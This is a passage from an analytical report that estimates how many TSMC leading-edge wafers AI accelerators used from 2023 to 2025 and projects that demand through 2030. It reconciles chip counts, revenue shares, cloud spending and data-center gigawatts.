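This calculation assumes that the racks use all the power. If cooling, storage and the network between racks used 20% of the gigawatt, the rest would power only 260,000 to 320,000 GPUs, and the same 55,000 wafers would work out to 172 to 210 per thousand GPUs. A forecaster should check whether a company's announced gigawatts include cooling before applying the conversion.

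The figure also applies only to Rubin. A gigawatt of Blackwells would mostly use N5 wafers. GB200 racks draw 120 to 140 kilowatts, so a gigawatt can power more of them than Rubin racks, for a total of 510,000 to 600,000 GPUs. At the 47 wafers per thousand GPUs calculated earlier, the Blackwells alone would take 24,000 to 28,000 N5-family wafers. A later chip that used more power per unit of silicon would need fewer wafers per gigawatt.

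### Checking the wafers per Rubin

Chiam and colleagues' example of moving phone wafers to AI gives a similar figure, 156 N3 wafers per thousand Rubins, or about 0.16 per Rubin. Their total of 0.7 million Rubins is rounded, so the true figure could be from 146 to 168 wafers per thousand.

The GPU dies alone need far less. At the 72% usable yield assumed earlier, a thousand Rubins take 47 wafers. At 50%, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, they take 68. The next table tests whether the companion chips can make up the difference. It uses large areas on purpose, to find out how much they could plausibly add:

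- The Vera compute die and the NVLink switch are each as large as a GPU die, and Vera's chiplets need half as many wafers as its compute die.
- Each ConnectX-9 is 200 mm² and each optical DSP is 100 mm², both on N3.
- The network between racks has three layers and is fully optical, and each of its switch chips takes as many wafers as one and a half GPU dies.

The areas of the network cards and DSPs are guesses. The 50% column assumes a defect density of about 0.21 per cm², roughly twice the earlier value, and applies it to the small chips too.

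| N3 chips for each Rubin | Wafers per thousand Rubins, 72% yield | Wafers per thousand Rubins, 50% yield |
|---|---|---|
| 2 GPU dies | 47 | 68 |
| Half a Vera CPU | 17 | 24 |
| Half an NVLink switch | 11 | 16 |
| 2 network cards | 8 | 10 |
| 0.08 data-center switch chips | 3 | 4 |
| 6 optical DSPs | 10 | 12 |
| **Total** | **96** | **134** |

Even with these assumptions, companion chips and poor yield do not fully explain SemiAnalysis's figure of 156 wafers. The higher total is 22 wafers short of that figure and is also below 146, the lowest value consistent with rounding. If the companion chips took half as much silicon as assumed in the table, the total at 50% yield would be about 101 wafers, leaving a third of the figure unexplained.

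With the large areas in the table, a lower usable yield of about 42% would close the gap. That yield is possible in Rubin's first year of production, but it is below Epoch AI's range, and no public measurement confirms it.

The TPU's wafer use in the phone example is also about three times the earlier estimate. Companion chips should add less to the TPU's wafer use than to Rubin's, because TPUs link directly to their neighbors and have no equivalent of the NVLink switch. The similar gap therefore suggests a cause that both chips share, such as lower N3 yields than the earlier calculation assumed. This evidence is weak because the TPU's die area is uncertain.

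It is also unclear whether the phone example counts companion chips, since Chiam and colleagues mention only accelerators. If the 156 wafers covered only the GPUs, adding the companion chips from the 50% column would bring the total to 222. A gigawatt would then need 73,000 to 89,000 N3 wafers, well above Patel's 55,000. The phone example and Patel's figure are more consistent if both cover the whole system, or if SemiAnalysis allows much less silicon for companion chips than the table does.

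A forecast can use the earlier high figure of about 160 N3 wafers per thousand Rubins for the complete system. The low figure rises from 47 to about 70 if companion chips take half as much silicon as in the table. That is 23,000 to 28,000 wafers per gigawatt, around half of Patel's estimate. The high figure should fall over time if poor early yields explain part of it, so a forecast to 2030 shouldn't hold it constant.

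More CPUs per accelerator would instead raise wafer demand. If agents raised the ratio from one Vera for every two Rubins to one for each, a thousand Rubins would need another 17 to 24 N3 wafers, about 18% more than the totals in the table.

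## Estimating how many wafers AI used from 2023 to 2025

Neither TSMC nor its customers publish the number of wafers that go into AI accelerators, so analysts estimate it. Counting the chips sold and converting them to wafers gives about 400,000 leading-edge wafers for 2025, a tenth of world output. Starting from the revenue that TSMC attributes to AI accelerators gives about 540,000 to 780,000. Both estimates leave out the CPUs and network chips in AI servers.

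### Counting the chips sold

Epoch AI's dataset of AI chip components, which covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2024 and 2025, is the most detailed public count.

Nvidia rarely reports how many chips it sells, so Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Nvidia's data-center computing business, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. It splits this revenue among chip models, mostly using Nvidia's comments on earnings calls, and divides each part by an estimated price. For 2025, it assumes $22,000 to $30,000 for an H100 or H200 and $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200, the first main Blackwell chip. For Google's TPUs, it uses the AI revenue of Broadcom, which handles their production, and an estimate of what Google pays per chip. For Amazon's chips, it relies mainly on a figure Amazon disclosed for Trainium2.

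Epoch AI's chip counts can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said in late 2025 that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells through October, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The model is higher for Hoppers and lower for Blackwells, so the differences partly cancel when the chips are converted to wafers. At the earlier rates of 23 wafers per thousand Hoppers and 47 per thousand Blackwells, Huang's numbers come to 233,000 wafers and the model's to 218,000, a difference of 7%. This supports the model's chip counts, but it doesn't test the yields assumed in the conversion.

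### Assigning the wafers to the right year

Epoch AI's detailed methodology uses a lag of 10 weeks between a finished wafer and a chip sale, with a range of 8 to 14 weeks. This is slightly less than the 12 weeks given earlier. Because a quarter has 13 weeks, the methodology assigns 10/13 of the wafers (77%) to the quarter before the sale and the rest to the quarter of the sale.

The lag matters most when sales are growing fast. Nvidia sold about 440,000 Hoppers in the last quarter of 2023 and about 690,000 in the next quarter, according to Epoch AI's sales data from January 2026. With the 10-week lag, TSMC finished wafers for about 630,000 Hoppers in the last quarter of 2023, 43% more than Nvidia sold that quarter.

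Some chips use wafers but never appear in sales. Epoch AI adds three groups of them for Nvidia:

- **Inventory:** Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026. Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80% of it to AI GPUs and divides by the production cost per chip, because companies record inventory at cost.
- **H20s:** Nvidia wrote off an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 of these reduced Hopper chips after the US restricted their sale to China in April 2025.
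- **H200s:** Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 of them in stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI spreads their production over the whole year.

The inventory adjustment may add too much to 2025. Nvidia's fiscal year ended almost four weeks into 2026, so its year-end inventory may include chips whose wafers TSMC finished in January. Google and Amazon don't hold unfinished chips on their balance sheets, so Epoch AI estimates their sales in early 2026 and shifts those back by the same lag.

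### Estimating the world's supply

To turn a wafer count into a share, Epoch AI needs the world's output of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers, which it calculates separately for each node:

**World wafers = TSMC's revenue from the node ÷ price per wafer ÷ TSMC's share of world capacity**

The estimate uses a central price of $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer (range $17,000 to $22,000) and $17,500 for a 5 nm wafer (range $16,000 to $19,000). It assumes that TSMC has 90% of world capacity (range 85% to 95%). In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers. Dividing this revenue by $20,000 gives about 400,000 wafers from TSMC, and dividing that by 0.9 gives about 445,000 worldwide.

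| | TSMC 3 nm revenue | TSMC 5 nm revenue | World 3 nm wafers | World 5 nm wafers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | $1.45 billion | $6.07 billion | 80,000 | 386,000 | 466,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $8.01 billion | $10.08 billion | 445,000 | 640,000 | 1,085,000 |
| All of 2024 | $14.3 billion | $26.8 billion | 792,000 | 1,703,000 | 2.50 million |
| All of 2025 | $25.6 billion | $38.0 billion | 1,420,000 | 2,409,000 | 3.83 million |

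Quarterly output more than doubled in under two years, and most of the growth came from 3 nm. By the end of 2025, the world was producing about 360,000 of these wafers per month.

The estimate for 2025 ranges from 3.3 million wafers, if all the prices were at the high end and TSMC's share was 95%, to 4.6 million, if all the prices were at the low end and its share was 85%.

TSMC reports each node as a percentage of wafer revenue, which excludes packaging and some other income, so applying that percentage to total revenue overstates the node's revenue. TSMC (2025) announced total revenue of $33.10 billion for the third quarter of 2025, with 3 nm at 23% of wafer revenue. Multiplying the two gives $7.6 billion, about 15% more than the $6.64 billion in Epoch AI's table.

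Epoch AI compares its results with SemiAnalysis's estimates of TSMC's 3 nm shipments in 2025, which are 215,000, 285,000, 300,000 and 385,000 wafers for the four quarters, or 1.19 million in total. Epoch AI's estimate is 1.28 million, 8% more. It is higher in every quarter, possibly because Epoch AI assumes a low price per wafer. Dividing TSMC's 3 nm revenue by SemiAnalysis's wafer count gives about $21,600 per wafer, which is still within Epoch AI's range. The comparison doesn't test the 5 nm estimate, which makes up 63% of the supply in 2025 and covers most of the wafers that AI used that year.

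### Yearly totals

Epoch AI has published several figures for the share of this supply that the four designers used in 2025. Its methodology gives about 10%, or 383,000 of the 3.83 million wafers, and the dataset announcement gives about 11%, or 421,000. A separate analysis gives about 12%, but it uses a 16-week lag and so compares the year's chips with the 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers supplied from September 2024 to August 2025, which gives 384,000 to 420,000. The choice of percentage makes little difference to the wafer count for 2025.

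For 2024, the methodology gives 7.1% of supply, or 177,000 wafers, while the announcement gives about 11%, or 274,000. Chip sales support the lower figure. Nvidia's sales in Epoch AI's data, shifted by the lag and converted at the earlier rates, come to about 112,000 wafers. To reach 274,000, the other three designers and Nvidia's unsold chips would have to account for another 162,000 wafers, more than went into all the chips Nvidia sold. In the methodology, Nvidia has 5.4% of supply, which leaves 1.7%, or about 42,000 wafers, for the other three.

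The components dataset starts in 2024, so the 2023 estimate uses chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 1.0 million Hoppers in 2023, including the H800, a version for China. Allowing for the 10-week lag, TSMC finished wafers for about 1.5 million Hoppers that year, or 34,000 wafers. Nvidia also sold about 290,000 A100s and A800s, but these 7 nm chips don't count as leading-edge.

Epoch AI puts the volume of Google's TPU v5e at 0.8 million chips in 2023, or 1.1 million allowing for the lag. If the chip is made on the N5 family and a thousand chips take 10 wafers, as they would if each were a single 400 mm² die, it used about 11,000 wafers. That brings the total for 2023 to about 45,000. The total would be about 30,000 counting only Hoppers at a usable yield of 85%, and about 60,000 including the TPUs with a Hopper yield of 50%.

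| Year | World supply | Share used by AI accelerators | Wafers for AI accelerators | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | | 45,000 | 30,000 to 60,000 |
| 2024 | 2.50 million | 7% | 180,000 | 180,000 to 270,000 |
| 2025 | 3.83 million | 10 to 11% | 400,000 | 380,000 to 420,000 |

The ranges for 2024 and 2025 cover only the differences between Epoch AI's published shares, so the real uncertainty is larger. By these estimates, AI used about nine times as many leading-edge wafers in 2025 as in 2023, with a range of roughly 6 to 14 times. The range is wide partly because it combines different yields for the two years. Poor yields in both years would raise wafer use in both, so the growth would change less.

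At least one outside estimate for 2023 is higher. PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips and bags $14.5 billion* (2023) cites the research firm Omdia, which estimated that Nvidia sold 500,000 H100s in a single quarter. Epoch AI estimates about 316,000 H100s and H800s for the third quarter. Omdia's figure looks too high, because even if all $14.5 billion came from H100s, the average price would be only $29,000. Epoch AI assumes about $31,000, and Nvidia was also selling A100s. If Hopper sales exceeded Epoch AI's figures by the same proportion all year, Hoppers would have used about 54,000 wafers, still within the range in the table.

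AI accelerators also took only a small part of the growth in supply. World output rose by 1.33 million wafers in 2025, and accelerators took about 220,000 more than the year before, a sixth of the increase. Epoch AI writes that Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four AI chip designers combined.

### The forecast of 688,000 wafers

Morgan Stanley forecast a much larger number for 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* (2025) reports the bank's February 2025 forecast of 688,000 wafers for AI processors, worth $14.57 billion, including 535,000 for Nvidia. The article calls them 300 mm wafers, which could mean either logic wafers or the wafers used in CoWoS packaging.

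The forecast's average price of about $21,200 per wafer suggests that it refers to logic wafers, since Epoch AI puts CoWoS wafers at $12,000 to $17,000. GMT8 Press also describes a Morgan Stanley figure of $14.5 billion for 2025 as wafer revenue from AI chips. The bank distinguishes the two types in a later report as well. Bao (2025), in *OCP Conference Focus*, gives the bank's 2026 forecasts with separate shares for CoWoS capacity and "AI computing wafers".

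The 688,000 total is probably close to Morgan Stanley's figure for 2025 only by coincidence. In the later report, Morgan Stanley expected CoWoS demand to grow by 70% to 1.154 million wafers in 2026, which implies about 679,000 in 2025. But Nvidia's part of the 688,000 total is 535,000 wafers, far above other estimates for 2025. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo put Nvidia's CoWoS orders for that year at about 370,000 wafers, and Epoch AI estimates 377,000.

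If the forecast counted logic wafers, it was about 70% higher than Epoch AI's estimate of actual use. The forecast includes companies that Epoch AI doesn't track, such as Tesla, Microsoft and Chinese designers, but those companies account for only a few percent of the total.

The forecast also looks too high for the packaging available. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.3 CoWoS wafers for each of Nvidia's logic wafers. Longport's *Morgan Stanley* reports a later analysis of several AI data-center projects with a ratio of about 1.5 (953,000 to 652,000). At these ratios, Nvidia would have needed 710,000 to 780,000 CoWoS wafers for 535,000 logic wafers, but Epoch AI estimates about 640,000 for the whole world in 2025. The forecast could fit only if far fewer dies per logic wafer were usable than Epoch AI assumes. The 688,000 figure is therefore unsuitable as a measured total of past demand.

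### Estimating wafers from TSMC's revenue

TSMC's accounts provide a way to estimate wafers without counting chips. If accelerators made up 18% of its $122 billion revenue in 2025, as assumed earlier, they brought in about $22 billion.

Part of this money probably paid for packaging. TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said on the January 2026 earnings call that advanced packaging made up slightly over 10% of revenue in 2025, up from about 8% in 2024. If all of the 2025 packaging revenue, around $12.5 billion, came from AI accelerators, that leaves $9.5 billion for logic wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent only $8.3 billion on CoWoS packaging, which would leave $13.7 billion. At $17,500 per wafer, $9.5 billion would buy about 540,000 wafers and $13.7 billion about 780,000.

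Epoch AI's chip count implies only $7.0 billion of spending on logic. Three things could explain the gap:

- **Price:** Epoch AI uses the same price for every customer on a node, although it acknowledges that prices vary with volume, contract terms and the product. If Nvidia pays more than average, the same revenue represents fewer wafers.
- **Yield:** If fewer dies per wafer work than Epoch AI assumes, its chip count would need more wafers.
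- **Scope:** TSMC may include revenue from designers or products that Epoch AI leaves out.

A total of 550,000 wafers could fit both methods. It would match the $9.5 billion at ordinary prices and the $13.7 billion at about $25,000 per wafer. The estimate from chip counts would rise from 400,000 to 550,000 wafers if the average usable yield were 52% instead of 72%, and 52% is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range. A forecaster could use 400,000 as the central estimate for 2025 and 550,000, or 14% of world supply, as the high one. If low yields explain the gap, the totals for 2023 and 2024 should rise too, and the growth rate would stay about the same.

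Even the high estimate of the wafer share is below the 18% revenue share, partly because of packaging and partly because advanced wafers cost far more than older ones. Epoch AI estimates that about 3.4 million of the 15.0 million wafers TSMC shipped in 2025 were on 3 nm and 5 nm, so 23% of the wafers brought in 60% of the wafer revenue. An AI company that buys only from these nodes will therefore have a much larger share of TSMC's revenue than of its wafers.

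Without packaging, accelerators account for 15 to 22% of leading-edge revenue. The earlier conversion gave 30%, which was too high because it included packaging.

### Why high-performance computing is a poor measure of AI

TSMC's high-performance computing (HPC) segment has grown quickly, but AI accelerators are only part of it.

| | HPC | Smartphones |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 51% | 35% |
| 2025 | 58% | 29% |
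| Third quarter of 2025 | 57% | 30% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 68% | 21% |

Accelerators brought in about 18% of total revenue in 2025, less than a third of the segment's revenue. Besides the PC and console chips mentioned earlier, the segment includes data-center CPUs, according to TweakTown's *TSMC posts $33.1 billion for the quarter, its best quarter in history*.

The segment's growth is more informative than its size. HPC revenue rose from $18.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $31.8 billion a year later, based on the $46.72 billion total that 郑 reports for the later quarter. That $12.9 billion increase was almost all of TSMC's growth. Smartphone revenue stayed just under $10 billion, so its share fell because the rest of the company grew. AI is the most likely cause of the HPC growth, but the segment figure doesn't separate accelerators from PC chips or from the CPUs and switches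 that TSMC sells for the same data centers.

Tom's Hardware used revenue from TSMC's HPC segment to argue that Morgan Stanley's forecast might be too low. It said that HPC brought in over $32 billion in 2024, mostly from AI GPUs and data-center CPUs. But the forecast excludes data-center CPUs, and the accelerators' share of the segment in 2025 suggests that they made up well under half of it in 2024 too. The $32 billion figure also seems wrong, because the article gives TSMC's total revenue for 2024 as $64.93 billion, while TSMC's reported growth of 35.9% to $122 billion in 2025 implies about $90 billion.

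By contrast, TSMC's accelerator figure leaves out some chips that exist only because of AI. In January 2026, Wei said that TSMC classes network chips as non-AI even though AI data centers need them.

### How large the errors are

The next table applies the earlier conversion rates to some plausible errors in the chip count for 2025.

| Error | Effect on the 2025 estimate |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's chips sold for 10% less than assumed | Too low by about 31,000 wafers |
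| $10 billion of Blackwell sales counted as H100s and H200s | Too low by about 4,000 |
| Unsold H20s and H200s left out | Too low by up to 30,000 |
| Trainium2 volume too high by 0.9 million chips | Too high by about 23,000 |
| CPUs and switches in Nvidia's servers left out | Too low by up to 110,000 |

An error in the assumed price has a large effect on the estimate because it changes the number of chips inferred from every dollar of revenue. Moving revenue between Hopper and Blackwell changes the wafer count only slightly, because Blackwell uses about twice as much silicon per chip but also sells for more. The cheaper H20 is a greater risk, since $10 billion of H20 sales would represent about 20,000 wafers, more than twice as many as the same revenue from H100s.

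The Trainium2 error in the table is the size of an actual revision to the chip count. In January 2026, Epoch AI listed 2.0 million of these chips for 2025. The count in the components methodology is now about 1.1 million. The table's estimate of the effect on wafer use assumes 25 wafers per thousand chips, the earlier rate for the TPU v7.

The largest error comes from Epoch AI counting only the chips inside the accelerator package, which leaves out host CPUs, network cards and switches. In the earlier calculation, the companion chips in a GB200 rack used at most 38% as much silicon as the GPUs. At that ratio, they would add at most 110,000 wafers to Nvidia's estimated 283,000 in 2025. In 2023, when most systems were Hopper servers, the ratio was closer to 18%, which would add about 6,000 wafers. Including these chips would therefore raise both the 2025 total and the growth since 2023.

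## Projecting AI wafer demand from 2026 to 2030

AI will probably use about 1.4 million leading-edge wafers in 2026, nearly three times as many as in 2025, counting host CPUs and network chips in both years. This estimate relies heavily on one research firm's model. Demand could reach 2 to 3 million wafers a year by 2028, depending on how fast cloud companies keep raising their spending.

### Why AI's share jumped in 2026

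Until 2025, AI chips and phone chips mostly came from different production lines. In 2026, Rubin, Trainium3 and many more TPUs need N3, which phone makers already use. Chiam and colleagues attribute the growth in TPUs to Google's own needs and to orders from customers such as Anthropic. Meta's MTIA accelerator is also moving to N3, in smaller numbers.

A March 2026 model projects that AI will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Both shares include host CPUs and network chips but exclude N5. Epoch AI's figure of 11% for 2025 includes N5 but excludes host CPUs and network chips, so a forecaster has to convert the shares into wafers before comparing them.

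### Turning the shares into wafers

SemiAnalysis estimates that TSMC shipped 385,000 N3 wafers in the last quarter of 2025, or about 128,000 per month. Wccftech's *TSMC 3nm & 2nm Wafer Output To Be Boosted By 20%* cites supply-chain sources who say TSMC originally planned N3 capacity of 150,000 wafers for the end of 2026 and later raised the plan to 180,000. These must be monthly figures, since 180,000 a year would be less than half of what TSMC shipped in that quarter.

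If output rises steadily from 128,000 to 150,000 wafers per month, TSMC makes 1.67 million N3 wafers in 2026. At a 59% share, AI uses about 985,000 of them. Under the higher plan, the total is 1.85 million and AI's share is 1.09 million.

The 437,000 N3 wafers planned for smartphones are consistent with these totals. If TSMC made 1.67 million N3 wafers, phones would use 26% of them, leaving 15% for PC processors and other non-AI chips. If it made only 1.07 million, phones would use the entire non-AI share.

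In 2027, 86% of N3 output would be 1.55 million wafers if production is 150,000 wafers per month, or 1.86 million if it is 180,000. New fabs would add to both figures.

AI also uses N5 wafers in 2026, because Blackwell still outsells Rubin. If about 100,000 of the 400,000 accelerator wafers in 2025 were N3, mainly for TPU v7 and AMD's MI350X, then the other 300,000, plus up to 110,000 for CPUs and switches, came mostly from the N5 family. If AI's use of N5 stays near 400,000 wafers, AI uses about 1.4 million wafers in total in 2026, compared with about 510,000 in 2025.

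The next table reconciles the 11% with the 59%, assuming that accelerators make up 70% of AI's wafers in 2026 and that world N5 output stays at 2.4 million.

| What the share covers | AI's share |
|---|---|
| 2025: accelerators, as a share of world N3 and N5 output | 11% |
| 2026: the same definition | 23% |
| 2026: with CPUs and network chips added | 32% |
| 2026: the same chips, as a share of TSMC's N3 output only | 59% |

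Growth therefore roughly doubles AI's share. The rest of the difference comes from adding more types of chips and leaving out N5, where AI has a smaller share.

### Is the jump believable?

TSMC's revenue from late 2026 supports the model. N3 revenue, estimated as N3's share of wafer revenue times total revenue, rose from $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $15.4 billion a year later, while smartphone revenue was flat. If the earlier N3 customers kept spending the same amount, new business made up 51% of N3 revenue by the third quarter of 2026. Most of that new business was probably AI, and AI already used some N3 wafers in 2025, so an AI share of just under 60% is plausible. The calculation can't separate AI chips from PC processors, and if existing customers paid higher prices, new business made up a smaller share.

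The model also requires other buyers to use far fewer N3 wafers. In 2025, AI used 100,000 and everyone else used about 1.09 million. Other buyers would have 685,000 in 2026, 37% fewer than the year before, and 250,000 to 300,000 in 2027. Phone makers are unlikely to cut production that much, but they can move to N2. Wccftech's sources expect N2 capacity to reach nearly 100,000 wafers per month by the end of 2026. Five months at that rate would more than replace a year of N3 phone wafers. SemiAnalysis projects that Apple's share of leading-edge wafers will fall from nearly 100% at N3 to under 50% at N2, which suggests that AI companies will soon compete for N2 too.

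Data-center power is a harder test of these wafer figures. At Patel's 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt, 985,000 N3 wafers would supply 18 gigawatts of Rubins. The N5 wafers would supply about 11 gigawatts of Blackwells, counting their CPUs and switches. Patel expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of capacity in 2026. Other countries will take some of the chips, and many wafers finished in 2026 won't reach a data center until 2027. Even so, the combined 29 gigawatts is believable only if data centers open considerably faster in 2027 than in 2026.

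Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) reports that wafer shipments for AI accelerators will rise 11-fold from 2022 to 2026. The estimates here show a larger increase over a shorter period, 22-fold from 2023 to 2026, from 45,000 accelerator wafers to about a million. The two may be consistent, because many AI chips in 2022 used 7 nm wafers, which the 45,000 figure excludes. The 11-fold increase can't be converted into a number of wafers without the 2022 count.

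### Projecting from TSMC's growth forecast

TSMC has raised its five-year growth forecast for AI accelerator revenue as orders have come in. It first expected growth in the mid-40s percent per year. In October 2025, Wei said the outlook was slightly better than that, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. In January 2026, TSMC raised the rate to the mid-to-high 50s for 2024 to 2029. Over five years, growth of 45% a year would multiply revenue by 6.4, while growth of 57% would multiply it by 9.5.

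In July 2026, Wei declined to update the number because demand was still rising, and said only that growth was stronger than before. In October he said of the January rate, "It probably will be higher." EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026) quotes him and adds that the measure excludes server CPUs.

If wafer use grew as fast as revenue, at 57% a year, accelerator wafer use would rise from 180,000 in 2024 to 1.1 million in 2028. Starting from the 400,000 wafers of 2025 gives 1.5 million, because wafer use more than doubled that year. The lower figure follows TSMC's forecast more strictly, since its rate is an average from 2024 and a fast first year leaves less growth for later years.

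Both results look too low given TSMC's expected 2026 revenue. TSMC's high-performance computing revenue was $70.8 billion in 2025. If TSMC meets its fourth-quarter revenue forecast and the segment's share of revenue stays at 68%, the segment will bring in about $117 billion in 2026, $46 billion more than in 2025. Accelerators brought in about $22 billion in 2025, so growth of 57% would add only $12.5 billion, or 27% of the segment's increase. If accelerators account for half of the increase, their revenue will double to $45 billion.

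Growth of 57% a year from there gives $111 billion in 2028. At the 2025 ratio of about 18,000 wafers per billion dollars, that is 2.0 million wafers, not counting wafers for CPUs and network chips.

### Why wafers grow more slowly than revenue

TSMC's AI revenue can rise without any additional wafers:

- **Price:** TSMC can charge more for the same wafer.
- **Node:** By Epoch AI's central prices, replacing a 5 nm wafer with a 3 nm wafer raises revenue by 14%.
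- **Packaging:** TSMC expects packaging to grow faster than the rest of its business and reach a low-teens percentage of revenue in 2026.

TSMC's N3 revenue doubled between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. SemiAnalysis put shipments in the earlier quarter at 300,000 wafers. Even if TSMC had reached its year-end target of 180,000 per month, it could have shipped only 540,000 in the later quarter, an increase of 80%. Excluding packaging and other income, revenue per wafer would have risen by about 10% at that volume, or by about 20% if TSMC shipped 495,000. Part of this apparent rise could instead reflect extra wafers from running the lines above their rated capacity.

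In July 2026, TSMC ruled out sudden large price increases because they would hurt its customers, but smaller increases still add up. If higher prices and the move to newer nodes each raise revenue per wafer by 5% a year, annual revenue growth of 57% would require only 42% more wafers each year. By 2028, the accelerator total would then reach 1.2 million wafers instead of 1.5 million.

### Projecting from cloud companies' spending

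Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned about $600 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Patel put spending across the supply chain at around $1 trillion. Only part of this spending buys chips for immediate use. He said much of Google's $180 billion pays for later projects, including deposits on power turbines for 2028 and 2029 and data-center construction for 2027.

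This makes it hard to convert dollars directly into chips, but a forecaster can assume that wafers grow in proportion to spending. Starting from 1.4 million wafers in 2026, spending growth of 25% a year gives 2.2 million in 2028, and growth of 50% a year gives 3.2 million. TSMC expects its total revenue to grow at about the lower rate through 2029, and its AI accelerator revenue to grow slightly faster than the higher rate.

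Some evidence suggests that spending will keep rising in 2027. Morningstar interprets TSMC's July decision to spend more on its own fabs as a response to higher 2027 budgets at the large cloud companies. But memory is taking a growing share of those budgets. Memory prices have risen, and Chiam and colleagues note that each Vera CPU comes with 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary memory, three times as much as a Grace. If memory's growing share reduced wafers per dollar by 10%, the range for 2028 would fall to 2.0 to 2.8 million wafers.

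### Projecting from gigawatts

Applying the same growth rates to Patel's 20 gigawatts gives 31 to 45 gigawatts of new US capacity in 2028. At his figure of 61,000 leading-edge wafers per gigawatt, that capacity would require 1.9 to 2.7 million wafers. The estimate excludes capacity outside the US and assumes that later chips need as much silicon per gigawatt as Rubin. Using the lower wafers-per-gigawatt figure calculated earlier would cut the result roughly in half.

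Announced gigawatts are less reliable than the yearly additions used here, because companies can announce a site long before they finance or build it. But leading AI companies have concrete short-term needs. Patel estimated in March 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic each had 2 to 2.5 gigawatts and would each have 5 or 6 by the end of the year. Together they would add about 6 gigawatts, which would take around 370,000 wafers if all the chips were Rubins.

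### Comparing the results

The next table extends each method to 2030. TSMC's forecast ends in 2029, so the 2030 figures based on it assume one more year of the same growth. None of the figures include the price and node adjustment described above.

| Method | Chips counted | Wafers in 2028 | Wafers in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's rate, from 2024 wafers | Accelerators | 1.1 million | 2.7 million |
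| TSMC's rate, from 2025 wafers | Accelerators | 1.5 million | 3.8 million |
| TSMC's rate, from estimated 2026 revenue | Accelerators | 2.0 million | 5.0 million |
| Cloud spending, growing 25 to 50% a year | Accelerators, CPUs and network chips | 2.2 to 3.2 million | 3.4 to 7.1 million |
| Gigawatts, growing 25 to 50% a year | All AI server chips, US only | 1.9 to 2.7 million | 3.0 to 6.2 million |

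SemiAnalysis's figures for AI's share of N3 imply 1.55 to 1.86 million AI wafers in 2027, not counting any on N5 or N2. The first two rows could therefore be right only if demand fell or leveled off in 2028, even after an allowance for CPUs and network chips. A range of 2 to 3 million wafers fits the other three rows better.

The projected range for AI demand widens to 3 to 7 million wafers by 2030. The upper half of that range exceeds the roughly 3.8 million leading-edge wafers the world made for all purposes in 2025. The projections are of what customers would buy if fabs could make enough wafers. The spending and gigawatt methods both start from SemiAnalysis's estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

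### Why demand could fall short

**Duplicate orders.** In a shortage, customers have a reason to request more than they need or to reserve capacity at two foundries. According to Chiam and colleagues, Tesla is preparing its AI5 and AI6 chips at both Samsung and TSMC. TSMC discounts its customers' requests to allow for inflated orders. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, a Korean account of the October earnings call, reports that TSMC still judged demand to exceed supply and expected a tighter market in 2027 than in 2026. This makes it less likely that duplicate orders explain the whole shortage, though it doesn't show how large they are.

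Much of the demand depends on whether a few AI companies can pay for computing. Patel said that OpenAI and Anthropic were the biggest customers of the companies building data centers. In the second half of 2025, investors doubted that OpenAI could pay for the capacity it had ordered, and for about four months some providers refused to sign contracts with it. The doubts eased after OpenAI raised $110 billion.

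Revenue could also fall short of projections. In March 2026, Patel projected that Anthropic would add $60 billion of revenue over ten months and need 4 more gigawatts to serve it. If Anthropic added only half that revenue, it would need 2 fewer gigawatts, or about 120,000 fewer wafers at the Rubin rate, which is 9% of AI's estimated wafer use in 2026.

Wei said in January that he had checked the large cloud companies' finances and that the companies were very rich. That is good evidence about the finances of Microsoft or Google, but weaker evidence about those of the AI companies that rent from them. The worry returned in October, when Asian chip stocks fell sharply on the day of TSMC's earnings call. 박 links the sell-off to concerns about interest rates, funding for AI investment and calls to slow AI development.

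TSMC has checked more closely over time whether power shortages or construction delays could leave its chips unused. In January, cloud companies told Wei that they had begun planning their power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. TSMC also looked at the supply of turbines, racks and cooling systems. By July, it was tracking the progress of individual data centers so that its chips would not end up in storage. By October, it had sent its own teams to inspect construction and power supply in the United States. 张 reports that the feedback was good and that TSMC considered the cloud companies well prepared.

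Other evidence is less favorable. ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026), a Russian account of these inspections, cites a June report that builders had started only half of the US data centers due to open in 2026. Patel also said delays had kept several providers, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, from delivering all the capacity they had promised.

If half of the 20 gigawatts slipped by a year, chips from around 600,000 wafers would have no data center ready on time. The June figure counts sites, not gigawatts, so the actual delay could be smaller or larger. Delays mostly postpone demand, so they would cause a larger error in a forecast for 2027 than in one for 2030, unless customers ran short of money while they waited.

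**More efficient models.** Better software lets a model answer more requests on the same chip. If this were reducing the need for chips, rents for the oldest ones would probably fall first. Patel said that GPT-5.4 is much better than GPT-4 and cheaper to run, yet rents for old chips rose. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and operate over five years, and some AI companies had recently agreed to pay $2.40 an hour for two or three years.

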